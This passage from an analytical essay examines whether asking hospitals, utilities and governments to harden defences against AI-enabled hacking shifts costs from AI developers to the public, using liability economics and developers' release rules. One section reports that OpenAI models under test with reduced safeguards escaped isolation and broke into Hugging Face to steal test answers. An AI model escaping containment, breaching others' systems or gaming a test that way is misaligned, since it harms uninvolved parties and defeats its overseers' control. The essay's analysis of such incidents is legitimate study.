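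He also suspected that the letter was self-serving publicity and "perhaps" a way to shift liability in advance from AI developers to the organisations about to be attacked, though he offered no evidence of that intention. Even if nobody intended such a shift, the slowness he describes would make it unfair, because a utility that had done everything it could might still be unpatched when attacked.

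### Overdue maintenance and new costs

Critics cannot count repairs that utilities should have made anyway as a cost of AI, and there are many such repairs. American agencies concluded that the hackers at Aliquippa probably exploited poor password security and a controller that anyone could reach over the internet, which required neither AI nor an undiscovered flaw. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70 per cent of the water utilities it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

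AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Hackers used to need a lot of time to learn how a particular water or power system works, and experts cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* say AI models are drastically reducing that time. On 18 August 2026, three American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 controllers. They named water utilities among the sectors at risk. SiliconANGLE describes the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which falls short of sabotage, but the effort this preparation required used to protect small utilities.

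A village that kept an old controller to save money was not necessarily neglectful. It may have reasonably judged at the time that nobody would spend weeks working out how to attack it. If AI cuts those weeks to hours, keeping the controller stops making sense, through no fault of the village. But after the attack on Aliquippa's water utility, no small utility could safely assume that hackers would ignore it, with or without AI.

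For equipment that would have needed replacing anyway, AI mostly makes operators pay for the replacement sooner. If a controller costs $100,000 to replace and would have lasted another five years, the utility could have set aside about $82,000 today at 4 per cent interest to replace it on time. Replacing it now therefore costs about $18,000 extra, or more if every later replacement also comes sooner. A critic can attribute this extra cost to AI, but the other $82,000 is ordinary maintenance.

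Emergency work adds to a utility's costs because it doesn't replace anything the utility would have done later. If AI doubles the number of urgent patches, the utility pays for overtime and additional shutdowns, and it risks a failed restart twice as often. It may also need better monitoring to detect attackers who work faster than its staff. These are the clearest new costs, but no public figures separate them from utilities' other security spending.

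In Alger's article, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, said AI is changing the economics of attack faster than organisations pay off their "security debt", the repairs they have postponed. The comparison with debt is a good one because operators put off the repairs themselves, and AI has made the delay more dangerous.

### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can also break things, which became a public worry when several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, give the following dates and explanations.

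| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which arrived late | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
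| 17 November | Apple | Its music, app and customer support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The nationwide grounding of flights was the longest in 25 years. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott also said there was no evidence of either. Later in the month, an anonymous source told the news agency that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, but its reporters do not connect that attack with the outages.

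Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, did connect an outage with AI, at least indirectly. He told Fox News that the patching that followed October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, including at the NSA. Researchers had used AI to help turn the PHP flaws into working attacks, so on his account the NSA outage was a side effect of fixing those flaws. The NSA's own explanation, scheduled maintenance, is compatible with Clayton's because such maintenance often includes installing patches, but the two accounts differ on whether the agency was rushing.

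The evidence for a wider pattern is weaker. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, repeats a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that attempts to close gaps found by AI models had caused the outages. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and it had begun installing the faulty fix months before the PHP alert. But it hasn't said what the fix was for, so nobody outside the company can rule out a security purpose.

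Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Clayton, the US intelligence chief, expects more outages. "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service," he said (quoted in Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). He was talking about companies and agencies modernising old infrastructure, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026), and that work was overdue before anyone used AI to look for flaws.

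Operators are still under pressure to patch quickly. On the day the NSA's network went down, American authorities urged organisations to update Java, another widely used programming language, to fix a flaw that the security company Calif said it had found with the help of AI. If Clayton is right about the NSA, one of the world's best-equipped technical agencies had trouble restoring systems after a hurried patch. A town's water authority would have less equipment and fewer people for such a recovery.

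### From security budgets to prices

A water utility recovers its security costs through bills, and a bank recovers them through fees and interest rates. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, spoke about inflation to the Economic Club of New York a couple of weeks before the 2026 G7 summit (Rev, *Carney speaks in New York City*). He named three lasting pressures on it: the growing fragmentation of trade, the rapid construction of power stations and data centres for AI, and the higher prices companies will have to pay for cyber protection.

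He attributed the cost of protection to Mythos, Anthropic's model, and expected "a big operating spend". Software companies have long been able to serve one more customer at almost no extra cost, but he thought this was no longer true because they would have to keep paying to protect what they sell. He was forecasting the resulting pressure on prices, which he said "we haven't yet seen", and he described the world as only "at the cusp". His remarks are therefore not evidence that cyber protection is already pushing up prices, and he put no number on the effect he expected. Higher security spending would raise prices once as companies passed it on, but it would keep inflation higher only if it kept growing faster than the rest of the economy.

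PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported in December that banks were increasingly frustrated at having to pay AI companies for protection against AI-powered threats. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", much as Gallagher had in August. These complaints fit Carney's forecast, but they don't show how much banks are spending or how much of that cost reaches their customers. Banks are also better placed than most, because they can afford the tools and have the staff to use them.

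### What governments do, and the American cuts

An operator without money or staff has to rely on help, much of it from governments. Governments collect reports of attacks and warn others, as the three American agencies did about the Siemens controllers. They also help victims recover and test the defences of operators that could not pay for a test themselves.

In the United States, much of this falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When the signatories of the August letter asked governments to fund cyber defence, CISA had already lost around a third of its staff, as Crellin noted. It had about 3,732 funded positions in May 2025, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees have left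 since President Trump took office in January 2025, and that industry leaders and local officials have told a senator the agency has become less responsive and gives less support.

The administration's 2027 budget request would reduce CISA to 2,865 positions, 867 fewer than before. Adding this cut to the thousand departures would count many of the same jobs twice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 301 of the positions the request would abolish were already vacant. By March 2026, CISA had fewer staff than the request would fund, according to Legis1, a publication that follows Congress. The request would therefore make most of the loss permanent.

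Greig puts the proposed cut to CISA's budget at more than $700 million, whereas AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and government technology, puts the net reduction at just over $385 million after transfers between offices, which would leave CISA with $2.49 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) adds that the administration drew up the request before Congress had settled the 2026 budget of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so neither figure measures a change from what Congress approved for 2026.

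Some of the cuts have little to do with hacking. The request would abolish 223 posts in a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed, and 63 posts concerned with bombing prevention and school safety. Others would fall on the operators that need help most. CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities strengthen their defences. It would also offer infrastructure operators about 60 per cent fewer penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in and report how they did it.

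CISA estimates that the requested cut could mean 240 fewer tests and would save $19.3 million, or roughly $80,000 a test. The 240 tests are 60 per cent of the total, which implies about 400 tests a year before the cut. At that rate, CISA would have needed 125 years to test every water system once, even if it tested nothing else. After the cut it would need more than 300 years. Free government tests could never have reached every operator, and under the request they would reach fewer.

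The same request also includes some increases, among them 53 more coordinators to work with the states and territories and $66 million more for protecting federal networks. Congress has the final say, and Republicans have approved some earlier cuts and resisted others, as Starks (2026) explains in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. CISA is also trying to rebuild, and in September it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for security clearance. But its nominee for director, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, avoided questions about its budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing in November, according to Geller (2026) in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.

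An American law protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill in September extended the law only to 11 December.

European governments have also been spending on cybersecurity, though their programmes are not directly comparable with CISA's, which include protecting federal networks and some physical security. In January 2026 the British government announced more than £210 million for a plan to protect its departments and public services. In 2025 the European Commission gave the EU's cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private companies that can help member states during a major incident. Both decisions came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they could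 not have been responses to its abilities.

The US federal government has been withdrawing from some hardening work, for its own reasons, which predate the letter, leaving that work to states, towns and infrastructure operators. This complicates the critics' claim that hardening moves costs from developers to governments, since AI developers are not to blame for the loss of federal money. It also means the signatories cannot count on that money when they argue that society will be ready.

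### Testing sewage for new diseases

The examples so far all concern computers. Google DeepMind's proposal to look for pandemics in wastewater, which Shah and colleagues listed as an example of hardening, helps test whether the same objection holds in biology.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sewage workers collect samples, laboratories test them, and state and local health departments use the results. In 2023 the CDC awarded Verily, a health company then majority-owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, a five-year contract worth about $38 million to do some of the testing. That is under $8 million a year, but it excludes the costs of collecting samples and of the other laboratories and health departments involved.

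Most of this testing looks for known viruses. The sequencing that Shah and colleagues propose could also reveal a previously unknown disease, because it looks for any genetic fragment that is multiplying. It costs more because a laboratory has to read a huge number of harmless fragments, mostly from bacteria, to find a rare harmful one.

Suppose a new virus accounts for one in a billion genetic fragments in a city's sewage, and its share doubles every four days. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments per sample can expect to see it about once. A laboratory that reads ten million has to wait until the share is a hundred times larger, which takes between six and seven doublings, or almost four weeks. Each doubling of sequencing therefore gives about four days of earlier warning. Health officials have to decide how many of those days are worth paying for, based partly on how likely they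 think a dangerous outbreak is.

AI could affect that decision if it helped someone create or spread a dangerous pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious natural pandemic is 2 per cent a year and that AI adds half a percentage point. AI would then account for a fifth of the risk that the sewage tests guard against. Its share of the cost could be smaller, because a system already worth having for natural diseases needs only an extension, such as more sampling sites or deeper sequencing.

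The objection that hardening makes the public pay for AI risk is much weaker for sewage testing than for emergency patches. A patch protects a pump only against attackers, while sewage testing also detects diseases that have nothing to do with AI or malice. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered booster vaccinations to the city's children aged one to nine. Developers might reasonably owe something for the extra days of warning that AI makes necessary, but London would have needed sewage testing even without AI.

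## Whether outside defences weaken a developer's own safeguards

When hospitals and water utilities defend themselves better, a criminal who misuses an AI model does less damage, so the model's developer has less reason to spend money on preventing misuse. Critics fear that developers will respond by weakening their safeguards, which would be moral hazard. Economists worked out decades ago under what conditions this kind of fear is justified, using examples such as road accidents and trampled crops.

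### Care by two parties

Many accidents depend on the behaviour of both the person who causes the harm and the person who suffers it. The economist Steven Shavell used drivers and pedestrians as his example in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A driver can prevent accidents by driving more carefully or driving less, and a pedestrian can prevent them by looking before crossing or walking less.

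If the law makes drivers pay only when they were careless, they will take care but drive too much, because a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If the law makes drivers pay for every accident unless the pedestrian was careless, drivers will take care and drive the right amount, but pedestrians will walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on the two parties' care and the harm done can lead both to take care and also to drive and walk the right amount. Each would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount, and they can't both bear it.

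A developer chooses how many models to release and how many people can use them, much as a driver chooses how many miles to drive. If it were liable only when its safeguards fell below some standard, it would meet the standard and then release as widely as was profitable. Utilities and hospitals would pay for the attacks that still got through. Good safeguards on each model would therefore answer only part of the critics' complaint about cost.

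Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to treating such cases simply as one party harming another, because restraining the first party harms it too. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the greater harm. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Three steers destroy $6 worth a year and four destroy $10 worth, while a fence costs $9 a year, so the fence is worth building for four steers but not for three. If the neighbours can bargain at no cost, they will reach the cheapest arrangement whoever is liable, and liability will only determine which of them pays.

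Developers can draw on this argument. Withholding a model protects a water utility from criminals, but it also keeps the model from programmers who would have used it to find flaws in their own code. Coase's work also supports the critics, because he thought that bargaining often costs too much to happen, and that the initial legal rights then affect the outcome. Thousands of small water utilities can't each negotiate with OpenAI over how much care it takes. If they start out paying for attacks, they will probably keep paying, even where better safeguards by OpenAI would have cost less.

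The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a simpler test, under which whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply bears the cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1998) applies it to accidents that either party could have prevented alone. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) states the assumption that one party's precautions are enough by themselves, in which case only the party that can take them more cheaply should do so.

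A utility can stop some break-ins at almost no cost by changing a default password, so under Calabresi's test it should bear the cost of those break-ins. Where a model could help thousands of criminals write an attack, training it to refuse is probably cheaper than preparing every utility. But safeguards sometimes fail and patches often come late, so neither developers nor utilities can prevent most attacks alone. Preventing those attacks depends on how much care each side takes when it knows what the other is doing.

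### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how hardening can make a developer less careful. Suppose a serious attack would do $100 million of harm. Safeguards would cost the developer $4 million, and hardening would cost the public $10 million. The chance of harm is 30 per cent with neither, 15 per cent with safeguards alone, 12 per cent with hardening alone and 3 per cent with both. The developer bears 30 per cent of any harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, and the public bears the rest.

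| Measures taken | Expected harm | Cost of the measures | Total cost | Developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Safeguards only | 15 | 4 | 19 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Hardening only | 12 | 10 | 22 | 3.6 | 18.4 |
| Both | 3 | 14 | 17 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The total cost to society is lowest, at 17, when the developer adopts safeguards and the public hardens. But the developer considers only its own costs. If nobody hardens, it pays 8.5 with safeguards and 9 without, so it adopts them. Once the public has hardened, it pays 4.9 with safeguards and 3.6 without, so it drops them.

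The public's cost then rises from 10.5 to 18.4, and the total from 19 to 22. The public has spent 10 on protection, but its chance of harm is 12 per cent, only slightly lower than the 15 per cent it faced when the developer was paying for safeguards.

The developer changes its mind because hardening leaves less risk for safeguards to remove. Without hardening, safeguards prevent expected harm of 15, so the developer gains from adopting them if it bears at least 27 per cent of the harm (4 divided by 15). With hardening they prevent only 9, and the developer has to bear at least 44 per cent. Hardening therefore changes the decision only for a developer that bears between 27 and 44 per cent of the harm. Below that range the developer rejects safeguards with or without hardening, and above it the developer adopts them either way.

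Nobody knows what share of the harm a real developer pays for, but there are good reasons to think it is well below the whole. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that someone who causes harm may expect to pay for only a fraction of it. The victims may be unable to find out who was responsible, the damage may exceed what the responsible party owns, insurance may already have covered it, or it may be spread so thinly that few people bother to sue. The first reason matters most for AI, because a hospital that has lost its files to a criminal usually can't tell which model, if any, the criminal used.

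Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, add that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Customers can stop buying a product they think is unsafe, but a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes never bought the car. Similarly, a water utility harmed by an AI product it doesn't subscribe to can't respond by cancelling. Askell and colleagues also point out that safety work can lose a company its lead over rivals as well as money, so safeguards may set a company back by much more than the salaries of the people who build them.

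In the example, the public would harden only if the developer had no safeguards. If the developer has adopted them, hardening would cut the expected harm by 12, but the public would save only 8.4 of that and would pay 10 to harden. If the developer has none, the public pays 18.4 with hardening and 21 without. Each side therefore acts only when the other doesn't. The developer prefers the outcome in which the public hardens, and it can bring this about by convincing the public that safeguards will fail.

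Sharing the harm in different proportions doesn't solve this. Both measures would be taken only if the developer bore at least 44 per cent of the harm and the public at least 83 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. Schäfer and Schönenberger reach the same conclusion for any rule that splits losses in fixed shares, because each party would have borne only a fraction of the harm it prevents.

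The example leaves out that real safeguards come in degrees, that nobody knows the probabilities, and that "the public" is many organisations that can't decide together. It also assumes that developers care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for much of their paper, but they call it a kind of worst case and don't find it plausible, since the people who run and work for companies care about the effects of their products.

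### When hardening makes safeguards worth more

The result reverses if hardening makes safeguards more effective. Suppose hardening alone reduces the chance of harm only from 30 to 25 per cent, while hardening and safeguards together still reduce it to 3 per cent. Safeguards then prevent expected harm of 22 in a hardened society, compared with 15 in an unprepared one. A developer that bears 30 per cent of the harm expects to lose 7.5 without safeguards and 4.9 with them, including their cost, so it keeps them. Safeguards are worth their cost to a developer that bears at least 18 per cent of the harm, down from 27 per cent in an unprepared society.

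Security engineers often say that layers of defence reinforce each other, but a developer may drop its safeguards even when they do. In the original example, safeguards alone halved the risk and hardening alone cut it by 60 per cent. If each had cut the risk by the same proportion when combined with the other, the risk would have fallen to 6 per cent. The example assumed 3 per cent, so the two measures did reinforce each other, and the developer still dropped its safeguards. Its decision depends on how much risk the safeguards remove in absolute terms, and outside defences leave less risk to remove.

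Whether hardening replaces a developer's safeguard or makes it more useful depends on the kind of safeguard. Once a hospital has patched a flaw, it matters much less whether a model refuses to help someone exploit it, so patching and refusals tend to replace each other. Holding a model back for three months only postpones attacks if nobody patches anything, but if software companies use that time to fix their code, many of those attacks will never work. Monitoring can also benefit from hardening, because a developer that notices a customer attacking a hospital can warn the hospital, but the warning helps only if someone there can act on it at any hour.

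Even in this better case, the public's cost rises from 10.5 to 12.1 while the developer's falls from 8.5 to 4.9, because the public pays for all the hardening and the developer shares in the benefit. Hardening can therefore move costs onto the public, as critics say, even if no developer weakens a safeguard.

### What developers' release rules allow

If developers do count on other people's defences, their published rules for releasing models are a good place to look for evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists what the company may weigh before releasing a model that could help an attacker, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the record of earlier incidents and what other companies have already made public. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk if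 a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, so a rival's weaker safeguards can count in favour of a release.

Society's preparedness is not named on that list, but it can affect some of the other items. The consequences of misuse are smaller when the victims have good defences, and past incidents look less severe. Google DeepMind says its safeguards would not have to be as strong if the data suggested little attempted misuse. Hackers may well make fewer attempts when their targets are better defended, so successful hardening could lower the standard for safeguards without anyone deciding to lower it.

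Google DeepMind openly cites outside defences when deciding how well to protect a model's weights from theft. Besides its remark about adaptation to cyber attacks, it says that the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale manipulation counts against costly security measures. It argues for such measures for models that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because some of these threats are hard to defend against and a theft could do great damage.

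Yet Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for all three. It explains that the groups a weapons model would help most probably couldn't steal one. Cyber models have therefore not been given weaker protection than weapons models because of the remarks about social defences, though they might have been given stronger protection without them. Google DeepMind does recommend a higher level for a model that has greatly accelerated AI research, partly because its theft could damage society's ability to adapt.

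The company gives each of these judgements a sentence or two and describes no test of whether the defences exist. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If Google DeepMind overestimated how well utilities could cope with an attack, outsiders might not find out until after one happened.

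OpenAI's main rule is stricter on paper. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". The rule doesn't specify who must minimise them, so OpenAI could in principle count other parties' defences, although the framework goes on to discuss the company's own safeguards. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI's executives can reject recommendations from the internal group that advises on safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

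OpenAI also says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. With a public announcement, a hospital or utility would at least know that it had to rely more on itself. Google DeepMind makes no such promise when it weighs what rivals have released.

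These clauses show that developers could lower their safeguards in response to what others do, but not that any developer has done so because society was better prepared. OpenAI may also change or drop its clause, since it said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

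Anthropic combined hardening with restraint in its handling of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 partners, which used it to find flaws in their own software, and withheld it from everyone else. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and it promised a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards".

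During this period the delay and the repairs made each other more effective. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Attackers who later get an equally capable model will not be able to use those flaws against people who have updated Firefox. This resembles the case in which hardening makes a safeguard more useful, since the delay would have achieved much less if Mozilla had not used it to fix flaws.

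Anthropic also expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. It gave this as a reason to start the repairs early, but did not use it to justify releasing Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's condition for general release concerned only its own safeguards, and it didn't promise to wait until others had finished their repairs. By the end of July, two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were already in use. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended both for several weeks to comply with US export controls before restoring access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Some of the firmest limits on release that summer therefore came from the US government.

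Waiting for the repairs would have taken much longer, since by November Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic released its newer models while much of society was still unprepared. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards had improved enough by then, but outsiders can't easily check this because the company both set the condition and decided when it had met it.

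Helping defenders can also require a developer to loosen its safeguards. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, approved security professionals can use its models without some of the restrictions that block cyber misuse. They need this to test their clients' systems, which involves doing much of what an attacker does. But a criminal who stole an approved user's account would have the same freedom. The developer loosens these safeguards deliberately to help defenders, rather than through moral hazard, though an attacker would benefit in much the same way.

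### What other fields have measured

Some of the best evidence on moral hazard comes from insurance. In an experiment that began in the 1970s, RAND randomly assigned American families to different health plans. Families whose plan paid for everything used more medical care than families who paid part of the cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger cite 1989 work by White that found evidence that people avoid accidents better under a rule that gives careless victims nothing than under one that divides the loss.

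These findings support an assumption behind the invented example, that people are less careful about costs when they bear less of them. But neither finding shows whether a company becomes less careful when its potential victims protect themselves, which is what critics of hardening fear. That situation is closer to a driver who might speed up because every pedestrian wears a reflective jacket than to health insurance.

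Climate policy is a closer comparison, because a country that builds sea walls might feel less need to cut its emissions. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites climate findings, but they are about who gets the blame in public debate. According to those findings, explanations that blame individuals and explanations that blame the system tend to crowd each other out, because policymakers have limited attention. The findings don't measure how much care polluters take.

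The effect would be hard to measure in AI. A researcher would need to compare developers facing well-defended societies with similar developers facing poorly defended ones, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they sell them in much the same countries. Their safeguards also change every few months for other reasons, such as new capabilities, new laws and bad publicity.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

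In July 2026, a developer's own test harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, and it relied on isolating them from the outside world. Nolan reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

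Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and had already reported it to the police when OpenAI connected the activity with its own test days later. Hugging Face had to do this work because of an experiment it had no part in. A developer's usual defence, that criminals would have got the same capability from someone else, doesn't apply here because no criminal was involved.

Hugging Face's good defences limited the damage, as supporters of hardening would hope. There is no sign that OpenAI was less careful because it expected other companies to protect themselves. The case is therefore a clear example of an externality but poor evidence of moral hazard.

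OpenAI then did the opposite of what moral hazard predicts. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company was pausing work on Astra, a forthcoming model, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and it was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, Axios reports. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had also added monitoring, which required about 20 per cent in additional computing. Nine days later, OpenAI published its letter asking everyone else to harden their defences.

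OpenAI has continued to tighten its own rules since then. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to reach the Critical level and said it needed stronger safeguards. In November it published measures for the whole life of a model, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops training automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

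OpenAI tightened its own safeguards while calling on others to defend themselves, so asking for hardening did not lead it to relax, at least in the months after an embarrassing breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, links the tightening to both the breach and early evidence of Astra's abilities. OpenAI told reporters that it was not simply reacting to the breach.

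Everyone knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so OpenAI bore more of the consequences than it would have if an unidentified criminal had used its model. In the invented example, bearing a larger share persuades a developer to keep its safeguards. OpenAI's behaviour after July is therefore a better guide to how developers respond to harm that people can trace to them than to how they respond to ordinary misuse, which people usually can't trace to a developer.

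### The charge of shifting liability

Gallagher, the Viakoo vice-president, made the sharpest accusation about responsibility, suspecting that the August letter was "perhaps to pre-emptively shift liability" to the organisations about to be attacked. Alger printed the remark alongside comments from other security executives, several of whom saw the letter as a reasonable call for cooperation.

An open letter can't change who is legally liable for an attack, but it could affect a later lawsuit. In many places, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if it finds that the victim was careless, which requires it to decide what a careful victim would have done. If a criminal used a developer's model to shut down a hospital's wards and the hospital sued the developer, the developer's lawyers could cite the letter's advice to fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and ask why the hospital hadn't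 done so. If the hospital was still waiting for a manufacturer to approve the patch, the court ought to accept that explanation, but the hospital would still have to pay lawyers to present it.

The letter is weak evidence that anybody planned this. It asked AI companies for money, training and hands-on support, which a company trying to avoid responsibility would have little reason to put in writing. In October OpenAI also asked governments to require developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It wants to make the most of the defenders' head start, which it calls a "defender's window". A proposal for legal duties on developers doesn't look like an attempt to escape them, although OpenAI would naturally prefer duties it had helped to write.

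Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, read the letter as an admission that safeguards on models will not protect the rest of the internet by themselves. He concluded that defenders should assume attackers have very capable AI, because keeping it from them is unlikely to work for long. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but a developer that took it as a reason to spend less on safeguards would be doing what the critics fear.

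Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, was more concerned with tests like the one that reached Hugging Face. Before anyone tried such systems against real infrastructure, she wanted outsiders to review the plan, a second team to watch the test throughout, and a duty to report what happened. She also wanted liability rules so that an outsider harmed by the test would not be left "carrying the risk". Hugging Face could say whose test had caused the damage, but a town whose water stopped after an anonymous attack might never find out which model had helped. Its residents would probably first ask why the utility had not installed the patch.

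## The commercial interest of companies that sell security

Many of the companies that ask others to harden their defences also sell products for doing so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer tools that find flaws in customers' software, and Google also owns two well-known security firms. Critics call this a conflict of interest, because the companies earn more when people follow their advice. It is much easier to show that this interest exists than that it has distorted the advice.

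### What the companies sell

Google sells security through Google Cloud, the division that rents out computers and software. In 2022 it paid $5.4 billion for Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, which checks companies' cloud systems for weaknesses, closed on 11 March 2026, according to investingLive (2026). Google also has AI tools that find and repair flaws, and gives some of them early to members of its Fairwind Program.

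Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't say how much of its income comes from security. According to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Google Cloud Platform's revenue comes from cybersecurity products as well as AI infrastructure and data analysis tools. Google Cloud's total revenue was $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and its operating income tripled to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Security accounts for only part of this revenue, since Xinhua attributes the growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services.

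The price of Wiz gives a better idea of what Google hopes to earn. For an 8 per cent annual return on $32 billion, Wiz has to add about $2.6 billion a year to Google's profit, through its own sales or by attracting customers to Google's other cloud services.

Alphabet also told investors on its April earnings call that, as AI threats accelerated, its expertise was "driving strong demand for our agentic defense offerings", according to a summary by VectorShift, a software company. Alphabet did nothing wrong by telling investors this, but this demand means Google gains when customers worry more about AI attacks.

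OpenAI introduced its security programme, Daybreak, in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). OpenAI's models also reach customers through security firms. CrowdStrike uses them in Falcon, its main product, according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Selected for OpenAI’s Trusted Access for Cyber Program*. Palo Alto Networks said in August that it would use the Daybreak models in its customers' systems, SiliconANGLE reports. Both firms signed the August letter, and OpenAI may earn more when they sell more protection. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Security, which customers use to find and patch flaws in their own code.

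The security blog flyingpenguin verified 108 of the 116 signatures it checked on the letter. It lists 14 established security vendors and 15 security start-ups among them. At least nine other signatories, including HackerOne, 1Password and Snyk, also make their money from security, which brings the share of security companies to about 35 per cent. The share would be higher if it included the cloud companies and consultancies that sell security alongside other things. The total later passed 150 organisations, according to TechInformed, so the share may have changed.

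The blog found no hospital, water utility or government among the signatories, although the letter is largely about protecting them. It infers that OpenAI either never asked them or asked and was refused. There are more ordinary explanations. A public body may need weeks of approval to sign a company's letter, and a government is unlikely to sign a letter that asks it for money. The blog also says that the sellers signed "unanimously", but its own table lists seven established security vendors that did not sign, including Wiz, whose owner did.

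### The critics, and what they sell

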